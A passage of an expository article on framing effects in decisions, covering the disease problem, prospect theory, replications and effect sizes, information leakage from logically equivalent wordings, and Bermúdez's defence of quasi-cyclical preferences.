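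According to Tversky and Kahneman, people ignore the first stage when every option has the same result if a certain event happens, and the problem states the other probabilities as if that event had not happened. They also cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. People found the vaccine more attractive when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when they read that it worked in half of cases. Similarly, an insurance policy that covers fire but not flood can look like complete protection against fire or partial protection against losing the house.

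### How prospect theory explains the reversals

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, people form their frame and often simplify it, for example by dropping whatever the options have in common. In the evaluation phase, they value the options as they now see them and take the one with the highest value. Suppose a gamble gives outcome x with probability p, outcome y with probability q, and otherwise no change. Its value is

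V = π(p) · v(x) + π(q) · v(y),

with a slightly different formula when all the outcomes are gains or all are losses. This looks like expected utility, but v and π replace the utilities and the probabilities.

The value function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, which is whatever outcome the person treats as neutral. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less the further it is from that point, so the difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120. A loss also matters more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

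The weighting function π turns each probability into a decision weight. An impossible event has a weight of 0 and a certain one has a weight of 1. In between, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on both functions. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports their median estimates for the value function:

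v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Their weighting function was

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They estimated these numbers from choices about money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration. With the "saved" wording, the reference point is that all 600 people die, and each survivor is a gain. The two programmes are worth

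- sure option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- gamble: π(1/3) · 600^0.88 ≈ 0.336 × 278.5 ≈ 94.

With the "die" wording, the reference point is that nobody dies, and each death is a loss:

- sure option: −2.25 · 400^0.88 ≈ −439
- gamble: π(2/3) · (−2.25 · 600^0.88) ≈ 0.564 × (−626.6) ≈ −353.

A person with these values takes the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Loss aversion, which many people associate with framing, doesn't affect this result, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options under the "die" wording. The curve of the value function alone is enough to reverse the choice. With ordinary probabilities in place of the decision weights, the figures are 106 against 93 for gains and −439 against −418 for losses. The weights add little for gains, but they make the gamble much more attractive for losses.

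The same numbers also fit the choices between $30 and $45. The value of $30 is about 0.70 times the value of $45. A person prefers a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45 if this ratio is above π(0.80), which is 0.61, and prefers a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30 if it is below π(0.20)/π(0.25), which is 0.90. Since 0.70 is between the two, the person has both preferences. Explaining the two-stage game also requires the framing phase, in which people drop the first stage and then value what is left as a choice between a sure prize and a gamble.

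A reference point can come from how a person views their situation, rather than from anyone's wording. Tversky and Kahneman describe a person who has lost $140 at a racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. Someone who starts afresh with each race sees a possible gain of $140 and a possible loss of $10. Someone who is still counting the day's losses sees a chance to get back to zero, at the risk of being down $150 instead of $140. Prospect theory implies that the second person is more likely to bet, and long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. To understand the bet, an observer needs to know which view the gambler took.

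Animals show a similar pattern even when no wording is involved. Kühberger describes an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) in which starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Those used to seven, for which every outcome was a loss, were more willing to gamble than those used to one. This supports the idea that choices depend on a reference point, though the starlings learned theirs from real meals, while people in the disease problem have only read a sentence.

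Prospect theory describes choice only roughly, and it clearly fails in some cases. With a single set of values, it implies that everyone takes the sure option when lives are "saved" and the gamble when people "die". In the original experiment, 28 per cent of people in the first case and 22 per cent in the second did the opposite. Kühberger objects that the theory has no account of error, so it can't predict how many people will do this. The 1992 version also implies that the pattern reverses when the probabilities are small, so that people gamble for gains and play safe for losses. Kühberger and colleagues tested this in a 1999 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and didn't find the reversal.

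Fuzzy-trace theory, from the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, explains the disease problem without any curves. They argue that people reduce the numbers to their gist, so "some people will be saved" sounds better than "some people will be saved or nobody will", while "some people will die" sounds worse than "some people will die or nobody will". A 2023 study by Huizenga and colleagues compared four models and found that most people's choices fit a mixture of them. The framing effect is therefore much better established than its cause.

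### Risky choices, attributes and goals

In 1998 the psychologist Irwin Levin and colleagues divided framing experiments into three kinds with very different effects. One kind, risky-choice framing, rewords a choice between options that differ in risk, as in the disease problem.

Attribute framing rewords a single property of one thing, such as by calling beef 80 per cent lean instead of 20 per cent fat. There is no gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk doesn't apply. Most researchers think that a positive label works by bringing good associations to mind. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis, which covers 25 studies of food. The positive wording clearly improved people's attitudes to the food but hardly changed what they intended to do. The lung cancer study combines both kinds of framing, because it rewords the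 survival rate of each treatment within a choice between two risky treatments.

Goal framing rewords the reason for doing something. A leaflet can tell people that screening improves the chance of finding cancer early, or that skipping it reduces that chance. Kühberger reports that the average effects are very small and mostly not significant. A meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer found that messages about losses somewhat increased detection behaviour in the short run, but did not affect attitudes or intentions. If someone ignored a screening leaflet, which of these two wordings it used probably made little difference.

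Many studies of framing in politics don't keep the options the same. For example, a speaker may present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a cost to the government. The political scientist James Druckman calls this emphasis framing. Each version gives the audience different considerations, so people can respond differently without violating invariance.

### How large the effect is

Researchers often measure framing effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. When people choose between two options, researchers convert the percentages choosing each one to the same scale. As a guide, Kühberger equates a d of 0.60 with a rise from 36 to 64 per cent.

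The original disease problem gave an effect size (d) of 1.13, but later, larger studies have found an effect roughly half that size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated it with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found a d of 0.60. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86 per cent of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. They counted every sample whatever its result, so selective publication could not inflate their estimate.

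Meta-analyses give a wider range. Kühberger's first, in 1998, covered more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average d of 0.31. Twenty years later, Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it, corrected for selective publication and found 0.52. Such a correction normally lowers an estimate, because journals prefer significant results. Kühberger takes the increase as a sign that framing research has no publication bias, but experts disagree about how well the correction methods work. The effect also varied from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the task and study design. For problems closely modelled on the disease problem, the 1999 meta-analysis found that 63 per cent of people chose a sure gain and 41 per cent a sure loss, a difference of 22 percentage points.

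McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements and found an effect size of d = 0.50 between positive and negative wording when different people read each version. There was some evidence of publication bias in that field.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the disease problem much less hypothetical. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put it to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of d = 0.69. The effect was slightly larger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus, and smaller among those who recognised the problem. It also varied considerably between countries. The sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited through social media and nearly three-quarters of the participants were women.

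Gaines got a different result from 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020. He asked them to imagine they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy and that lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The share choosing the sure option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the "save" and "deaths" wordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that people think harder about a choice that feels real. Gaines's own data are weak evidence against this. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, and about 6 points among the other people he asked about this. His "save" wording also mentioned saving 200 "of those 600 people", which may have made it easier to see that the options had the same average result. Gaines compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large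 as the one from Klein and colleagues, but none was as large as the original.

The effect also appears in the newest large experiments, but its size depends on the exact description. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 1,427 people on many combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, people took the gamble in 23.8 per cent of choices about gains and 47.5 per cent of choices about losses. When every option mentioned both the good and the bad results, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 per cent. Earlier, mostly smaller studies had suggested that complete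 descriptions eliminate the effect.

In DeKay's standard comparison, describing the outcomes as losses doubled the share of people who gambled, but a narrow majority still chose the sure option. A description can therefore affect people's choices without changing which option the majority prefers. This result counts as a framing effect if the test is whether the groups differ, but as a failure if the test is whether most people gamble over losses, as prospect theory implies.

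Replications of one problem in the 1981 paper have had mixed results. In it, people buying a cheap item and an expensive one could save $5 by travelling 20 minutes to another shop. More were willing to go when the $5 came off the cheap item than when it came off the expensive one. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists a successful replication with 7,228 people, in which 49 per cent would make the trip for the cheap item and 32 per cent for the expensive one. In a 2025 replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, the figures were 11 and 7 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Few people wanted to travel in either case, which left little room for the wording to affect the choice.

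Most of these experiments use hypothetical choices. To create losses with real money, researchers usually give people a sum first and let them lose part of it. A person might choose between winning $2 for sure and a one-third chance of winning $6, or start with $6 and choose between losing $4 for sure and a two-thirds chance of losing it all. Kühberger and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payments in 2002 and found the usual framing effect only for larger amounts, while people offered small sums gambled under either description.

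### What the groups show about one person

Each person in the original study saw only one wording, so the result does not show that about three-quarters of people are susceptible to framing, although Kühberger describes it that way. Someone who took the sure option when lives were "saved" might also have taken it when people "die".

The results do set a minimum on how many people would switch. Suppose everyone has an answer to each wording, whether or not they are asked. Let a be the share who would take the sure option both times, b the share who would take it only under "saved", and c the share who would take it only under "die". Everyone else would gamble both times. Then

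a + b = 0.72 and a + c = 0.22,

and subtracting one from the other gives

b − c = 0.50.

Since c can't be less than zero, b is at least 0.50, so at least half of the people would have to change from the sure option to the gamble. The share who switch in either direction could be as high as 94 per cent, if nobody would take the sure option both times.

This calculation assumes that people who read "saved" would have answered like the other group if they had read "die" instead. Assigning people at random makes this true on average. Gaines describes the original assignment as random, but the 1981 paper mentions only "a second group of respondents". Even with random assignment, groups of about 150 leave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points around the 50-point difference.

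| Comparison | Option counted | Share choosing it under each description | Smallest share who would switch | Largest share who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, 1981 | Sure option | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Lung cancer study | Radiation | 18% and 44% | 26% | 62% |
| Two-stage and one-stage games | $30 | 74% and 42% | 32% | 84% |
| DeKay, standard wording | Gamble | 23.8% and 47.5% | 24% | 71% |

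(DeKay's figures are shares of choices, because each person made four.)

The range also matters when an experiment finds no difference. If 20 per cent of people switched in one direction and 20 per cent in the other, the group totals would be identical. A result like Gaines's shows that the wording had little effect on the totals, but the wording could still have changed many individual answers.

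An observer who knows only one person's choice can work out a little more than the table shows. Of the people who took the sure option when lives were "saved", at least 50 in every 72, or 69 per cent, would have gambled under the other wording. Of those who gambled when lives were "saved", anywhere from zero to 79 per cent would have switched. In the lung cancer study, at least 59 per cent of those who chose radiation after reading the mortality figures would have chosen surgery after reading the survival figures. That is a good reason for hospitals to print both sets of figures in their leaflets, but the remaining 41 per cent may have wanted radiation under either description, and a doctor cannot tell from the experiment which group a particular patient belongs to.

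## Checking that the two descriptions say the same thing

A difference between the groups shows that the wording mattered, but it shows a violation of invariance only if both wordings gave people the same information. Researchers normally check this by asking whether the two descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. That test is too weak. "85 per cent of patients survive for five years" and "15 per cent of patients die within five years" are logically equivalent, but a doctor chooses which one to use, and the patient may learn something from that choice.

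### Information equivalence

*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) proposed a stricter test. Two descriptions are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used.

In a later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie discuss why being told A can support different conclusions from being told B, even when A and B are logically equivalent. Experimenters can only tell people A, and what a participant then knows is that somebody said A. "The speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B". This is a problem for the argument in favor of the weaker test, which is that whatever follows from A also follows from B, so a person who knows A should choose exactly as a person who knows B would.

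Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the usual ones. Doctors quote its survival rate 80 per cent of the time if it is better and 40 per cent of the time if it is worse, and otherwise they quote its mortality rate. Out of 100 such treatments, the numbers would be:

| | Doctor quotes survival | Doctor quotes mortality |
|---|---|---|
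| Treatment is better than usual | 40 | 10 |
| Treatment is worse than usual | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that it is better | 40/60 = 67% | 10/40 = 25% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If C is some condition the listener cares about, and "A" is the description the speaker uses, then

P(C | "A") / P(not C | "A") = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C)].

The last fraction compares how often speakers say "A" when C holds and when it doesn't. If the two rates differ, a listener who isn't already certain about C learns something from hearing "A".

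What the patient learns can be enough to reverse a sensible choice. Suppose the new treatment has the 85 per cent survival rate, and the patient doesn't know how well the usual treatments do. They save 75 per cent of patients if the new one is better and 95 per cent if it is worse. A patient who hears the survival figure should expect the usual treatments to save

0.67 × 75 + 0.33 × 95 ≈ 82 per cent,

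and so should take the new one. A patient who hears the mortality figure should expect them to save

0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 95 = 90 per cent,

and should ask for a usual one instead. With these figures, a patient who wants the best chance of survival and chooses the same treatment under both wordings is ignoring evidence. The patient could also just ask the doctor how the usual treatments do, and the answer would make the wording irrelevant.

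### How speakers choose their words

Real speakers may not behave like these doctors, but in 2003 McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson proposed that they do, calling this the reference-point hypothesis. The reference point is the level a speaker compares against, such as the earlier or normal level. When speakers can describe something by either of two parts, they tend to name the part that is larger than at the reference point. They say a glass is half full if it was empty before and half empty if it was full. Listeners know this habit, perhaps unconsciously, and draw conclusions from it.

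*Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) gives the full results of one of McKenzie and Nelson's tests with listeners. Participants read about Mary, who left a glass on her kitchen table and came back to find its contents had changed. Mary then described the glass, and participants said whether it had more likely been full or empty before. The table gives the share who said it had been full.

| Contents now | Mary says how full it is | Mary says how empty it is |
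|---|---|---|
| One quarter full | 35% | 94% |
| Half full | 50% | 80% |
| Three-quarters full | 56% | 79% |

In every row, people were more likely to think the glass had been full if Mary called it partly empty, though the difference in the last row was not statistically significant. People were evenly divided when she called it "half full", so "empty" was more informative in that row. Fisher's likely explanation is that "empty" is the less neutral word.

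Speakers show the matching habit. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a six-sided die six times and report the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the results would often be surprising. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of participants reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on their die, but only 36 per cent did if it was the common one. Suppose a listener thinks the two dice equally likely, and that everyone who didn't report the blacks reported the whites. On hearing "black three times out of six", the listener should put the chance that the die was mostly white at

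0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70 per cent.

For someone who hears "white three times out of six", the chance is only 21 per cent. The invented doctors' figures, 67 and 25 per cent, were fairly close.

People seem to do this without noticing. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had a full glass and an empty one, and the experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and set out either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. They more often chose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one, and questionnaires showed that they had no idea what the experiment was about. A Japanese study, *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, found that a reference point shown only as a prime affected how people described a glass, although almost none of them reported any effect. The Japanese speakers slightly preferred "empty"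 to "full", whereas English speakers in McKenzie and Nelson's work had preferred "full" by 72 to 28 per cent. What a listener can learn from a word therefore depends on how speakers of that language normally talk.

Speakers can also reveal their opinions by how they describe something. In a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues, people playing supervisors gave a research team a larger budget when told that 30 of its 50 projects had been successful than when told that 20 of the 50 had been unsuccessful. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a team to a manager. Some had read about a team of leaders in their field with revolutionary successes and valiant failures, and others about a hopelessly incompetent team with the same success rate. Those who read about the impressive team were much more likely to report its successes. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason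 to think that the speaker admires the team, and may reasonably give it more money.

### From what listeners infer to what they choose

Listeners might draw these conclusions but still prefer 85 per cent survival to 15 per cent mortality only because "survival" is a pleasant word. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the two explanations by splitting the usual experiment between two groups. People in the first group read one of the two wordings and said what they inferred about the reference point. People in the second group received these inferences with a full description that gave both figures. Although nobody in the second group saw a one-sided wording, they gave higher ratings when the inferences came from people who had read the positive one. The inferences are therefore enough to produce a framing effect, though pleasant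 words may still add to it.

A second experiment tested people who had less to learn from the wording. Those who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect when they rated a basketball player, but not when they rated a medical treatment, so the difference wasn't just that they were more careful in general. Bayes' theorem implies the same pattern. A patient who is already 95 per cent sure that the new treatment is better than usual should rise to 97 per cent after hearing about survival, or fall to 86 per cent after hearing about mortality. That gap is 11 points, compared with 42 points between 67 and 25.

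A recent test comes from *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The sentence "girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the two are equal, but it makes boys the standard of comparison. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys had done equally well on school tests. Half read sentences comparing girls with boys, and the rest read sentences comparing boys with girls. Everyone then said which group was naturally more skilled and copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most.

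The comparison sentences strongly affected the 29 per cent of people who didn't copy any of them out. In this group, 77 per cent picked boys when boys were the standard and 35 per cent when girls were. Among those who did copy one out, the figures were 51 and 29 per cent. Holmes and colleagues also gave everyone a separate test, using invented groups, of how well they could infer a speaker's beliefs from such sentences. People who did better were more likely to pick whichever group served as the standard. The same was true in the second experiment, which included groups without a stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming.

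These readers may have understood the writer correctly and still reached a bad conclusion. *Framing provides reasons* (2022) treats framing as implicit testimony, and testimony is only as reliable as the speaker's knowledge. A doctor who quotes the mortality rate probably knows how other treatments do. A writer who makes boys the standard reveals at most a belief about boys, and the readers had results from about seven million students in front of them, which showed no difference. To defend a choice on these grounds, an observer has to show that the listener could infer something relevant from the wording and that the speaker was likely to know the subject.

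### Whether "200" means exactly 200

The disease problem describes its two programmes either both as gains or both as losses. A hint that the outcome is good, or that the speaker is optimistic, would therefore apply to both and wouldn't obviously favour either. Critics have instead asked whether the two descriptions of the sure programme mean the same thing.

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel argued that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". A reader who does so might expect about 250 survivors from the sure programme. The gamble still saves 200 on average, because its best result is already that everyone lives, so the sure programme is better. Someone who reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400" might expect 450 deaths and so only 150 survivors, which makes the gamble better. On these readings, the majority in each group chose the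 programme that saves more lives on average, and the two groups were solving different problems.

Mandel tested this by changing the numbers to "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", and the framing effect disappeared. With "at least" it came back. Most of the people he asked about the ordinary wording said they had read the numbers as "at least".

Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin replied in 2016 with a study that removed the ambiguity in a different way. They used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach participants that if 600 lives are at stake and a programme saves 200, the other 400 die. Participants who understood this still showed a clear framing effect. Fisher counts their work among several failures to confirm Mandel's results. One possible reason for the conflict is that "exactly 200 people will be saved" also reminds the reader that nobody else will be. That reminder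 could weaken the framing effect even in people who never read "200" as "at least 200".

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, raise another objection to the "at least" reading, even though they think most framing effects are not irrational. Gambles for money also produce framing effects, and people offered a sure $500 are unlikely to take that to mean $500 or more. The "at least" reading may therefore excuse some of the people who answered the disease problem, but it can't fully explain risky-choice framing.

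The philosopher of language Bart Geurts argues that if two phrases have the same meaning, swapping them shouldn't change the meaning of a longer sentence. But "it's good that 200 people will be saved" is a natural thing to say, while "it's good that 400 people will die" is monstrous, so he concludes that the phrases aren't synonyms. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt this argument. They reply that if the two phrases give the chooser the same information, it is unclear why a difference in meaning should justify a different choice.

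### Options with a missing half

The standard disease problem has another flaw in that it states both possible results of the gamble, that all 600 people are saved or that nobody is, but only half the result of the sure programme. Readers of the "saved" wording are told that 200 people live and have to work out for themselves that 400 die, while readers of the "die" wording are told about the 400 deaths and have to work out that 200 live. This mismatch favours the sure programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second.

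Kühberger noticed this in the 1990s and added the missing half, so that participants read, for example, that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. The framing effect disappeared in that experiment. DeKay and Dou concluded in 2024 that mismatched descriptions cause only part of the effect. In DeKay's larger 2026 experiment, completing the descriptions cut the gap between losses and gains from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9, which suggests that the mismatch may cause a little under three-fifths of the effect.

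The share who gambled over gains hardly moved, so almost all of that change was in choices about losses. People who read only about what they were sure to lose seem to have thought too little about what they would keep. Failing to work that out is less serious than choosing differently with all the facts on the page. The remaining 9.9 points are harder to excuse this way.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people in the disease problem compare "some" with "some or none" instead of the exact numbers. Researchers can test this against prospect theory by deleting the "none" part of the gamble, leaving only a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved. In prospect theory the deleted part contributes π(2/3) · v(0), which is zero, so leaving it out should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory both programmes now mean "some people are saved", so the gist no longer favours either. Kühberger reports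 that deleting stated parts of the gamble radically changes framing effects, which is hard for prospect theory to explain. But a reader who sees only the one-third chance may wonder what happens otherwise, so the experimenter needs to explain that beforehand, as Chick and colleagues did with their lessons and quizzes.

Whether a framing effect is irrational depends on what causes it. A person who reads "200" as "at least 200" has different beliefs under the two wordings and may be choosing sensibly both times. A person who knows all the numbers, sees that they match and still decides by "some" and "none" has the same information both times. If fuzzy-trace theory is right about that person, the framing effect is a real violation of invariance, even if thinking in gists is useful on other occasions.

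Speakers' wording may also reveal which programme they prefer. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they favoured, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee that would decide. Of those who favoured the sure programme, 81 per cent described it by the number saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who favoured the gamble. If the committee initially thinks the two preferences equally likely, it should put the chance that the speaker favours the sure programme at 63 per cent after hearing "saved" and 27 per cent after hearing "die".

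This would help justify the usual answers to the disease problem if people took the problem's wording as advice. But Sher and McKenzie's speakers nearly always described the gamble by both the number saved and the number who would die, whichever programme they favoured. The standard problem instead describes both programmes in terms of lives saved, or both in terms of deaths. Sher and McKenzie called their results preliminary. Seventeen years later, McKenzie and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established that speakers describing risky choices choose between gain and loss wordings for reasons that would justify how listeners respond.

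### When the wording is chosen at random

In most framing experiments the researchers assign the wording at random, so it carries no hint about which option is better. Participants don't know that, so someone who treats "15 per cent die" as a warning is responding sensibly to a speaker who, as far as they can tell, picked those words for a reason. Researchers can run a fairer test by telling participants that the wording was chosen by chance. In the doctor example, if a coin decides which figure to quote, patients hear about survival half the time whether the treatment is better or worse. The chance that the treatment is better then stays at 50 per cent under either wording, and a patient who still prefers it under one of them can't defend the preference as an inference.

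Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, ran this test with 439 students who imagined they were recruiting for a basketball team. They rated a player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Half of them read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrasing, and the other half read that a computer had picked it at random. Students rated the player higher when they read "made 40%", and there was no detectable difference in this effect between the two groups.

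Leong then tried a more natural case, in which a friend in a supermarket picks up a package of beef with a torn label and describes it as either 85 per cent lean or 15 per cent fat. In some versions the tear had removed the other figure, so the friend read out the one that was left. In others the friend gave the missing figure and must have chosen to work it out, which ought to make the choice of words more informative. Across two studies with 436 and 381 students, this difference did not change the size of the framing effect.

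These are the clearest signs of a true violation in attribute framing, since the students responded to words that told them nothing, according to the story they had read. They don't rule out a role for inference, though. Sher and McKenzie had suggested in 2006 that drawing conclusions from wording may be like reading faces. If Bob knows that Sue's mouth turns up at the corners because of a nerve disorder, she may still look happy to him. A habit that usually gives good information can persist even when the person knows it shouldn't, and the result is still an error in that case. Some students may also have skimmed past the sentence about the computer. After rating the player, they answered only basic questions about themselves, so no question tested whether they had taken it in.

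People stop responding to the wording when the speaker is trying to beat them. Leong paired 146 students as speakers and listeners in a computer game. The speaker saw two cups and sent a message describing one of them by how full or empty it was. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the hidden one. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right. For the next 16, the speaker scored only when it was wrong.

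| | Both players want a right guess | Speaker wants a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Listener guesses "fuller" after a "full" message | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after an "empty" message | 33% | 50% |

Speakers changed too. At first they sent the "full" message in 76 per cent of rounds when the hidden cup was emptier and 27 per cent when it was fuller. Once the players' interests conflicted, the figures were 58 and 60 per cent, so the messages were no longer informative and listeners were right to ignore them.

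The game has two weaknesses as evidence about ordinary conversation. Players saw the result of every round, so listeners may have learned from their scores that the messages had become useless, without thinking about the speaker's motives. The form of the question also mattered. Leong ran a further cooperative version in which listeners said whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the one described. Pairs then settled on the opposite code as often as the natural one, each in 40 per cent of rounds. Some players in the original game may just have been matching the word "full" to the answer "fuller".

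*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports the broadest set of tests so far, covering six preregistered experiments and 1,211 people. The experiments compared wordings such as "a 90 per cent chance of winning" and "a 10 per cent chance of losing". The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker was a competitor, but only occasionally when the speaker seemed less free to choose the words, and then mostly when the same people saw both conditions. Leong's results therefore look less specific to one game. People seem to be good at discounting a speaker's wording when the speaker wants to mislead them, but not when the speaker didn't really choose it.

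To establish a true violation in a risky choice, an experimenter would have to rule out all the other explanations at once. Each option would state both halves of its result, with "exactly" in front of the numbers. The participant would watch a coin toss decide the wording, which is harder to skim past than a sentence about a computer, and would then answer questions to confirm that they understood the options and the toss. If people who passed those questions still took the sure programme more often under one wording than the other, they couldn't have learned anything about the programmes from the speaker's choice of wording, so any defence of their choices would need another basis.

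## Deciding whether a description can supply a reason

Some people value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even though they know that both descriptions fit it and learn nothing from the wording. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some of them in his book *Frame It Again* (2020) and in work from 2022, arguing that different descriptions can supply different reasons. But according to Ivanković (2022), who reviewed the book, Bermúdez accepts that people are irrational if they still prefer "25 per cent lean" beef to "75 per cent fat" beef after being told that the two are the same.

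### One outcome under two descriptions

Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play. His fleet is on its way to attack Troy but has no wind, and a prophet tells him he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can think of killing her as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. If he refuses, he fails his ships and people. Bermúdez says that Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

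Let o be Iphigenia's death, F₁(o) and F₂(o) the death under its two descriptions, and a the alternative of refusing. Writing ≻ for "ranks above", Agamemnon's preferences are

F₁(o) ≻ a ≻ F₂(o).

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Truly cyclical preferences run in a circle, so there is always another option the person would rather have. If Agamemnon's preferences were about outcomes alone, they would be cyclical too, because he would rank the death above refusing and refusing above the death. Bermúdez avoids this by claiming that people have preferences about framed outcomes, meaning outcomes under a particular description. The death under its two descriptions, F₁(o) and F₂(o), then counts as two separate items in the ranking, one above refusing and the other below it.

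Agamemnon thinks of both descriptions himself, rather than having someone else reword the problem for him. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that "frame" can mean either the words an experimenter gives people or a person's own picture of a problem. Bermúdez's argument is mainly about people who hold two such pictures at once. Ivanković describes another of Bermúdez's examples, in which George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, sees an enemy soldier running away with his trousers hanging down. Orwell can see the man as a fascist or as a fellow human being. Bermúdez thinks Orwell can keep both views after deciding whether to shoot, and may have mixed feelings as a result.

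Temptation is a more ordinary case. People often discount a delayed reward steeply over the first few days and more gently after that. A common formula values an amount A due in D days at A/(1 + kD), where k measures the person's impatience. With k = 0.2, the values are:

| Reward | Value today |
|---|---|
| $10 today | 10.00 |
| $11 tomorrow | 9.17 |
| $10 in 100 days | 0.48 |
| $11 in 101 days | 0.52 |

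Someone may plan to wait for $11 rather than take $10 a day earlier when both rewards are far off, but want the $10 when it is available at once. Bermúdez suggests that this person can also think of the later reward as "having resisted temptation". Suppose they value it at 10.5 under that description. They then rank having resisted above $10 today, and $10 today above $11 tomorrow, although having resisted and getting $11 tomorrow are the same outcome. Bermúdez argues that a person who waits for this reason is choosing what they most prefer, and so is exercising self-control rationally.

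### From a complex situation to conflicting preferences

Bermúdez bases his theory on three hypotheses. The first is that a frame works by making a single feature or value of a decision stand out, which changes the person's emotional response. The second is that quasi-cyclical preferences are likely when a decision has so many sides that the person can neither ignore all but one of the frames nor fit them into a larger frame. The third is that such preferences can be rational when a complex response to a complex situation is rational.

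Psychologists can investigate how frames work and where these preferences occur, but deciding whether the preferences are rational requires an argument. Bermúdez starts from the claim that people facing a complex decision should consider all the reasons that bear on it. Some reasons are visible only within a particular frame, so a careful person will take up several frames and may form different preferences in each. These preferences, he writes, "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them". At a minimum, he requires that the frames not contradict each other or depend on false beliefs.

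Much of this is convincing. An Agamemnon who saw only a religious duty would have overlooked something terrible about what he was doing. Bermúdez calls that a failure of rationality, though Ivanković asks whether it might be a failure of thoughtfulness instead. But the conclusion about preferences doesn't follow, because a person can notice conflicting considerations, be torn between them and regret what they gave up without having conflicting preferences. Similarly, a judge should take both sides of a lawsuit seriously, but can't decide the case by awarding the same house to both.

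In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn (2024) uses the example of Jean Valjean from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Another man is about to be punished for offences that Valjean committed long ago. If Valjean gives himself up, he saves the man but ruins a town that depends on his business and charity, and abandons Fantine and her child. He spends a night describing the choice to himself in different ways. Dohrn agrees that this is a rational way to deliberate, and allows, for the sake of argument, that it could make quasi-cyclical preferences rational as a response to the situation. He calls this input-rationality.

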